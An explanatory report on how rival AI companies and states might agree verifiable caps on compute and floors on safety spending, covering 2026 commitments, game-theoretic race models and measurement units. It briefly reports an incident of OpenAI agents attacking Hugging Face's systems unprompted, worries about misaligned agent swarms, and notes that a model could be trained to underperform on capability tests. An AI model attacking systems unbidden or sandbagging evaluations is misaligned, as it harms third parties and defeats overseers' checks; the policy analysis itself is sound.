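# Verifiable, mutually binding limits on AI compute and safety spending under uncertainty

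## What would a binding limit on AI compute or safety spending be, and has anyone agreed to one?

A mutual limit on AI development is an agreement in which rivals accept a common rule about how much computing power they use, or how much they spend on safety. Suppose two companies are competing to build the most capable AI models, and each has data centres with capacity equivalent to one million Nvidia H100 chips. They agree that each will use no more than 500,000 chips' worth of that capacity to make its models more capable, and at least 100,000 chips' worth to make its models less likely to cause harm. The rest can go to serving customers. Each company gives up some speed on condition that the other does too. Two rival states could make the same agreement on behalf of all the developers in their territory.

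"Compute" means either the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation these perform. A company's capacity at a given moment is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Calculation adds up over time and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. A company that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days performs as many operations as one that runs 50,000 identical chips equally hard for 200 days, so a limit on FLOP would treat them the same, while a limit on chips could allow only the second. Neither unit reflects gains from better algorithms. "Effective compute" includes them by multiplying physical compute by the gain, so if a new method halves the calculation needed for a given result, effective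 compute doubles with the same chips.

Training forms a model by adjusting its internal numbers over large amounts of data or practice tasks. Inference is running the trained model, for customers or inside the company. Capability research is work that makes models more capable, including training and experiments. Safety research is work that makes them less likely to cause harm, including alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside it) and testing. These categories overlap. For example, a company that runs its current model to write the code for the next one is using inference for capability research, which a limit on training alone would not cover.

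In the example, 500,000 is a cap, the most a party may use or spend, and 100,000 is a floor, the least it may use or spend. Both are quantity instruments, which fix an amount and let its cost vary. If capability research turns out to be far more valuable than A and B expected, they still stop at 500,000 and give up more by stopping than they expected. A price instrument is a tax, fee or subsidy that fixes the cost of an extra unit and lets the amount vary. For example, A and B might pay a dollar for every chip-hour of capability research and do as much as they found worth the money. A collar lets a price or quantity move only between a lower and an upper bound. For instance, the cap might start at 500,000 and change with new evidence, but never fall below 400,000 or rise above 600,000.

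Lawyers call a limit binding if breaching it has consequences, such as a fine or the end of the other side's obligations, while economists call it binding if it forces someone to act differently. If A and B signed an enforceable contract to stay below two million chips, it would be legally binding but would change nothing, since neither company has that many. A voluntary pledge to stop at 500,000 would change a great deal if both kept it, though neither could enforce it. Here, "binding limit" has the lawyer's meaning, and "constrain" is the clearer word for the economist's.

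### What each side would have to observe

To verify B's compliance, A has to know roughly how many chips B has and where they are, including those B rents in somebody else's data centre, because a cap on declared chips doesn't limit undeclared ones. That would be enough to check a cap on total compute. But the agreement in the example limits one use of compute, and the same chip can train a new model in the morning and test a finished one in the afternoon. To check how B divides its compute between training and testing, somebody has to see the records of computing jobs, or work inside the company and talk to the people who run them.

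B could also evade the floor by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research. Whether the parties set the floor in money, staff or a minimum share of compute, an inspector would need to know what the staff or the chips were doing.

Verification must also be fast enough for the complying party to respond. A breakout is one party's secret advance beyond the agreed limit, and the response window is the time the complying party has to detect it and act before losing its position. If six months of hidden work would give B a lead that A could never make up, an inspection that correctly identifies the breach after eight months is too late to help A.

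The rivals may be companies or states. When they are companies in one country, their government can turn their agreement into law, punish a company that cheats, or forbid some agreements under antitrust law. States have no such authority above them, so a state that catches its rival cheating has to respond itself, for example by dropping its own restraint. The two levels are connected because a cap on American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leading AI developers as agreeing that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

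Two unknowns make it hard to set the numbers in any such agreement. One is how much would be lost through restraint. A company that slows down may lose customers, a state may lose a military or economic lead, and patients may wait longer for drugs that AI would have helped to find. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects safety measures to have "significant costs" but considers them worthwhile. Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Both remarks, which appear in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, are judgements by people who run the companies concerned.

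The other unknown is how capable or dangerous the next systems will be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He worries partly because AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in Scientific American, has called the industry's talk of that process a "hype train". The dispute is over the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. An agreement could set a risk ceiling, a maximum permitted hazard, but its parties would first need a way to estimate how close they were to it.

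### What the companies have agreed

As of early December 2026, rival companies and states had announced no binding cap on compute or binding minimum for safety spending. They had made several weaker commitments in the previous five months.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for a pause or commit to slowing down or spending more on safety. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed considerably. Danny Sawyer of Google thought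 deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatures are good evidence that many developers want the option of slowing down, but not that they would accept any particular cap.

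"Pacing" has no settled meaning. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified level of capability. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. A compute cap could serve either purpose, but a company can endorse both definitions without accepting a cap.

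Pressure for a more definite arrangement grew in September. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Amodei published his essay the same month. He wrote partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any instruction to do so. His plan has three steps:

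- Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

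Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The commitment doesn't set an amount of compute or spending. It could still matter for a later limit, because evaluators inside a company are well placed to see how it divides its chips between capability and safety research. Amodei calls this access the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable.

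The other two steps are proposals. For the international one, Amodei described four levels of agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. The easiest is to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next three, in order of difficulty, are testing models before release, setting a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and slowing AI development as a whole. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. The comparison helps explain why the parties might agree, since both sides keep most of what they have. But inspectors can count missiles, while the rate of AI progress has no agreed unit, so the parties would have to choose something countable, such as compute, to stand in for it.

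Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected instead that the plan would have a handful of powerful companies in one country set the limits for a technology that affects everyone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump signed it with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies commit to monitoring the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, empowering an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bringing in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and giving an independent board committee oversight of the whole process. None of these commitments caps compute or sets a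 minimum for safety spending, so a company could meet all four while doubling its capability research each year.

The Accord is not binding either. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* makes clear that it is not legally enforceable. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both report success against different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the commitments to become law. Those meetings could be used to negotiate limits, but nobody has promised to do so.

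In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Such a law could bind every company under American jurisdiction, and could include a compute cap if Congress chose that form of speed limit. Amodei also listed actions Anthropic had already taken towards the framework, but these don't bind its rivals.

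Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators, but their access seems narrower than he originally described. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the companies have not granted full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is one observer's reading, but the motive is plausible, and companies would have even more reason to limit access for inspectors who worked for a competitor or a foreign government.

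### What the United States and China have agreed

At the end of a three-day summit in Washington in late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments committed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com's staff, quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

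US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each government would choose which incidents to report, whereas verifying a compute cap would require information that a government might prefer to withhold, such as the location of its largest data centres. Neither side has agreed to provide that information.

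Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding restricts one use of AI but does not limit compute. Its standing is also uncertain because no written statement after the talks included it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi's position more loosely, as a wish to work together so that AI "remains under human control" (reproduced in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

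The United States imposes a legally binding restriction on compute by controlling which AI chips China may buy. The restriction is not mutual, because China has not consented to it and the United States accepts no limit on its own compute in return. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as a second-tier chip. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the two countries negotiate over safety, and Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead. A mutual cap would require the United States to limit its own compute while it is ahead.

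## When would rivals gain from limiting themselves together?

A joint limit can appeal only to rivals who would each do better if both slowed down than if both raced. Even then it may not last, because each may do better still by racing while the other slows down.

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, which a catastrophe would destroy for both. If they behave alike, each can expect half of it. If only one of them advances, it can expect 80 and its rival 20. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both show restraint, 25 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Multiplying each side's expected share by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives these payoffs:

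| | B shows restraint | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A advances** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

A and B each get 45 if both hold back and 30 if both advance, so both prefer the first outcome. But each gains 15 by advancing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 60 by advancing and 45 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 30 by advancing and 15 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so if neither side can check on the other, each has reason to expect a breach, and they end up with 30 each.

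Some changes to the payoffs remove the problem. If being ahead mattered less, so that a lone advancer could expect 55 instead of 80, advancing alone would yield about 41, less than the 45 from joint restraint. Holding back while a rival advanced would yield about 34, more than the 30 from racing. Each rival would then hold back without any agreement.

The result changes if the danger is greater, say a 50 percent chance of catastrophe with one side advancing and 70 percent with both. Advancing alone would then bring A 40, less than joint restraint would, so A would hold back if it expected B to. If it expected B to advance, A would race, because racing would bring 15 and holding back only 10. Joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A promise is useful in this case because each side wants to keep it if it expects the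 other to.

With the original payoffs, a penalty for advancing would also work if the expected loss were more than 15, such as a 50 percent chance of losing more than 30. The penalty could be that the other side stops holding back. If the payoffs in the table recurred every year, A would gain 15 in the first year by cheating and lose 15 in every later year, so it would not benefit as long as it valued next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If B took two years to notice, that threshold would rise to 71 percent. If A could turn its head start into a permanent lead, B's response might come too late to matter.

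### Choosing safety and speed

The table fixes the risks in advance, but developers can choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, and the chance that this AI works safely equals that team's safety level. "Enmity" is how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

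When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and the maximum capability is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(n × e), where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. The level is capped at 1, which is full safety. Two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

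Information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, and in this case it stays at 67 percent if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. Verification would reveal some of the same facts, but this result may not apply to it, because these teams choose only once and so can't make their restraint depend on what they see the others do.

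*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The firms can race, which means developing at top speed. If both start at the threshold, they can instead pace, which means advancing at the same rate as the threshold and so avoiding any risk of disaster.

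Their choice depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth they give up by pacing:

- If the hazard is below what both would give up by pacing together, they race.
- If it is above what one firm would give up by pacing alone, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slowed.
- In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

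The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the threshold's speed as a fraction of top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β is how fast its profit falls with its rival's capability. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would prefer pacing. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival races throughout ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, so it needs to expect the rival to slow down too.

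The firms can pace without a contract if each would respond to a breach by racing from then on. That threat is weaker if a firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, because the rival can race in secret until then and keep the lead it builds. In the middle range, when the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay before each sees the other's models is short enough. With the profit and discount rates of the example and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest delay that works under Fudenberg and Koh's formula is about 0.6 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but less than 0.1 when it is 0.6. (A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time.) So the less dangerous the firms think AI is, the sooner each has to see what the other is doing. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before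 release.

The result also depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the threshold, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, whereas a floor on safety spending would be meant to speed it up.

### How much of the race is about winning?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has quantified these incentives in several single-author preprints that share a model. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every domain. In it, compute doubles every six months, and a company moving at full speed uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Progress accelerates because compute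 grows and better models do research faster, so the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that protects against every later model. The hazard at any moment is:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. A year of safety research at the full-speed share adds enough to the stock of safety knowledge, S, to cut the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A pause in capability research stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, so delay helps only if the extra safety knowledge removes more hazard than the extra months of exposure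 add. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

Gan assumes that at full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. Gan's assumption about how much safety research reduces risk is also based on that example, which puts the risk of catastrophe at about 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. Gan's results therefore depend on these judgments and on Gan's own assumptions about research.

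Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the model to ask why three competing labs would race at full speed. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by enough, and Gan calculates how much is enough under different conditions:

| Condition | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
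|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab bears all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help a lab win | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets every lab's research share | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, since labs prefer profits sooner. Another 0.5 points come from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.

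Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk. The share of that reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on the order of removal. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, with an average of 65 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, the share is 69 percent when the contest is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, with an average of 44 percent. The claim that labs race mainly to win is therefore much stronger if AI is very dangerous.

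Gan set the contest's strength so that the labs would choose to spend half their compute on research, rather than measuring that strength. The 7.5 percent is therefore whatever the other two motives can't explain, and might include motives the model leaves out, such as revenue from customers along the way. Leaving out that revenue also helps explain why the common rule allows almost no capability research and stretches the takeoff period to 69 months. If the rule may delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, it can lower the risk only to 47 percent.

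A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that binds all three.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because its audits leave each lab free to choose how much capability research it does. The audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research. But when Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 percent, the racing labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk falls to 4 percent. The model doesn't represent the audits themselves, so it can't show how well they would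 find and fix dangerous behaviour.

Gan finds that labs would slow down as much as under a common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable, because none could get ahead. But real releases come with delays, and they would also help foreign rivals.

### Would fear of catastrophe be enough?

In the opening example, greater danger made both sides willing to keep to joint restraint if they trusted each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant mental work. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which ranges from 0, where both states get the same payoff, to 1, where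 the loser gets nothing. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. Both states then suffer a harm, C, which can be larger than 1.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for C, about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above the higher threshold, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

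The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that defeat is less bad than a catastrophe. The loser gets 0 even when the winner takes everything, while a catastrophe costs it C. A government that thought domination by its rival was as bad as losing control of AI would in effect set C at 0 and race. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but not of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

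Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. A developer who waits still suffers if the rival deploys an unsafe system, so the harm from a catastrophe counts equally against waiting and deploying, and doesn't affect the choice. The prospect of coming second still does, so both developers deploy even when they expect to be worse off for it.

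The two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. In the opening example it always does. Even if B advances, A lowers the risk from 40 to 25 percent by holding back. If B would cause a catastrophe with the same probability whether or not A held back, A would gain nothing by waiting, however terrible the outcome. This is a reason to negotiate early, before each side has concluded that the other will race regardless. Tan proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize, both of which change the payoffs directly.

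### How should unequal rivals divide a limit?

So far the rivals have mostly been equals, but the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, according to an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Suppose A has 1.6 million chips and B has 100,000. The form of the limit then decides how much of A's advantage survives:

| Rule | A's chips | B's chips | Ratio |
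|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap of 400,000 | 400,000 | up to 400,000 | 1:1, once B has caught up |
| Fixed ratio of 8:1, with A at 800,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 8:1 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | 800,000 | 50,000 | 16:1 |
| Freeze at current levels | 1.6 million | 100,000 | 16:1 |

An equal cap favours B, which can quadruple its stock of chips while A gives up three quarters of its own. An equal percentage cut preserves A's relative lead, and could hurt B more if its remaining chips are too few to train a leading model. A freeze favours whichever side would have grown more slowly. It stops B from catching up if B is building data centres faster than A, and from falling further behind if A is building faster. A fixed ratio lets both sides grow and can favour either, but they have to agree on the ratio.

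Companies may find it easier than states to agree on mutual limits. Fudenberg and Koh describe a race in which the firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader eventually slows or stops and lets it catch up. A leading company might accept that to protect its profits from a disaster, but a government that sees its lead as a matter of national security probably wouldn't.

A ratio of chips is also a poor guide to the ratio of capabilities, because the follower learns from the leader. ChinaTalk's analysis puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models. The second figure builds on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should be worth about 13 months. The institute estimates that China recovers about half of that lead through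 distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers can also wait for training data to become cheaper, or copy methods that American labs have proven. These estimates are rough. The first relies on model release dates, and the analysis suggests that the true lead may be two months longer because American labs delay releasing their best models.

If every doubling of compute counts equally, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each adding a little over three months to the lead. Halving American compute while Chinese compute stayed the same would then shorten the American lead by about three months. The loss could be smaller in practice, because China would have less new American work to learn from.

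### Would restraint hand over the lead?

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that rivals won't slow down too. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cites Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In an account of how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic calls for democracies to build a commanding lead by tightening controls on advanced chips and disrupting distillation. It warns that the alternative is a destabilizing neck-and-neck race.

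Both sides must keep to a mutual limit for it to answer the objection that slowing down lets a rival catch up. But even a unilateral slowdown may shrink the US lead less than critics expect. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, if US labs restricted their compute or their use of AI to automate research, the US would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. If the labs instead held back each new model for six months of testing, China would also get models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might not shrink at all. But the labs would keep developing more capable models internally, and the delay would do little to reduce the danger from those.

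The argument that an American slowdown would also slow China is weaker if China depends less on American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts, the United States should gain a larger lead, but slowing down would do less to slow China. The safeguards may not keep working, because resellers offer access to American models through overseas proxies and users can still see the steps a model takes when writing code.

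*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates how long a leader could stop before a follower overtakes it. The follower starts six months behind, does its own research and closes part of the gap each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows there is less to learn, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The 12-month figure is again a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the estimate matches it only if 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

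China may also be pursuing what Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls a "fast follow" strategy, in which it expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models may lag in the meantime. It would compete by applying AI in manufacturing and infrastructure, where it is already strong. If China is following this strategy, safety rules for the most advanced American models would have less effect on the outcome of the competition.

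A large lead gives the United States more room to slow down but makes China less likely to accept a joint limit, because a freeze or an equal percentage cut would lock in China's disadvantage. China would probably want something in return, such as access to American models, a share of the profits from them, or a ratio that shifts in its favor over time.

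## What should a compute cap count?

Two rivals who agree to halve their compute must also agree on how to measure it. They could count the computation used in each training run or over a whole year, the chips, the electricity, the money spent, or what the finished models can do. A good measure would be observable by a rival, rise with the danger, and leave no easy way to stay under the limit while defeating its purpose.

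### From chips to FLOP

The number of FLOP in a training run is the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times the maximum operations each chip can do per second, times utilisation. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

OpenAI's GPT-4 makes a convenient example. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. With 95 days and an assumed utilisation of one third, the sum is:

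- 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57 million chip-hours
- 57 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion operations = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full utilisation
- 6.4 × 10^25 × 1/3 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days could conclude only that the run used at most 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To work out how much it actually used, the inspector would also need the utilisation. At 50 percent utilisation, the same chips would have done 1.5 times as much calculation as they did.

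An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so a company with 500,000 H100s, the cap in the opening example, could repeat the GPT-4 run in about a day and a half. Over a year it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 230 runs of that size or one run 230 times as large. A limit on chips therefore caps the total compute for the year but lets the company divide it among runs as it likes. If the limit were instead 10^24 FLOP per run, the same company could do about 5,000 runs a year, and more if it bought more chips. Rivals who want to restrain both the largest model and the overall amount of experimentation need both limits.

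In practice, a chip cap also discourages very large runs. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, told the publication Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He thought it would have been irresponsible to use about half of them on one run for three months, because the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

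### Comparing six quantities

| Quantity | Can a rival observe it? | Does it track danger? | How could a party comply and defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Only through job records or access to the data centre | Partly, but it misses better algorithms and inference | Do several smaller runs, each building on the last |
| Total FLOP per year | Roughly, from the number of chips | Partly, and it can include inference | Put the whole year's allowance into one run |
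| Installed chips | Fairly well, though some may be hidden | Loosely | Move chips from customers to capability research |
| Electrical power | Fairly well at large sites | Loosely | Install more efficient chips |
| Money invested | In part, from company accounts; state budgets can be secret | Weakly | Buy where chips, power or labour cost less |
| Measured capability | Only with access to unreleased models | Most directly, for the abilities that the tests cover | Train a model to underperform on the tests |

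Broadly, the more closely a quantity tracks the danger, the harder it is for a rival to observe. Chips are among the easiest to observe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that a leading developer needs thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain. If the cap counts chips in H100-equivalents, a party can't get around it by replacing old chips with the same number of faster ones.

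A power cap has no such correction. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100 but draws less than twice the power (700 watts against 400), so a company that replaced its A100s with H100s under a fixed power cap would gain about 70 percent more computing capacity. Power is more useful for checking the number of chips a company declares. Half a million H100s draw 350 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling, and that much power use is hard to conceal.

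Money is a poor unit for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a billion dollars buys about 32,000 of them. If the next generation of chips offers twice the calculation for the same price, a spending cap would allow twice as much compute. A government can also help its companies buy more compute under the cap by supplying them with cheap electricity and land. A spending cap does have the advantage of covering researchers' salaries and training data, which a chip cap leaves out.

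A capability limit has a different drawback, because a developer can calculate before a run how many FLOP it will use but can only guess what the model will be able to do. A test can show that a model is over the limit only once the model exists, and the developer then has to lock it away or delete it.

### Two draft treaties that limit training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

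Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the largest existing training runs. By the estimate above, GPT-4 used 21 times as much compute as the ban would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, and gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, also exceeded the limit, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a run at the limit would then produce a better model than it does today. People could keep using existing models under the ban.

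The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At one-third utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 23 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run large enough to require monitoring, but could not finish a prohibited run in any useful time.

The draft treaty's most contentious provision would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The ban is there because better methods can reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than was used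 to train GPT-4. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. In the monitored runs, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods.

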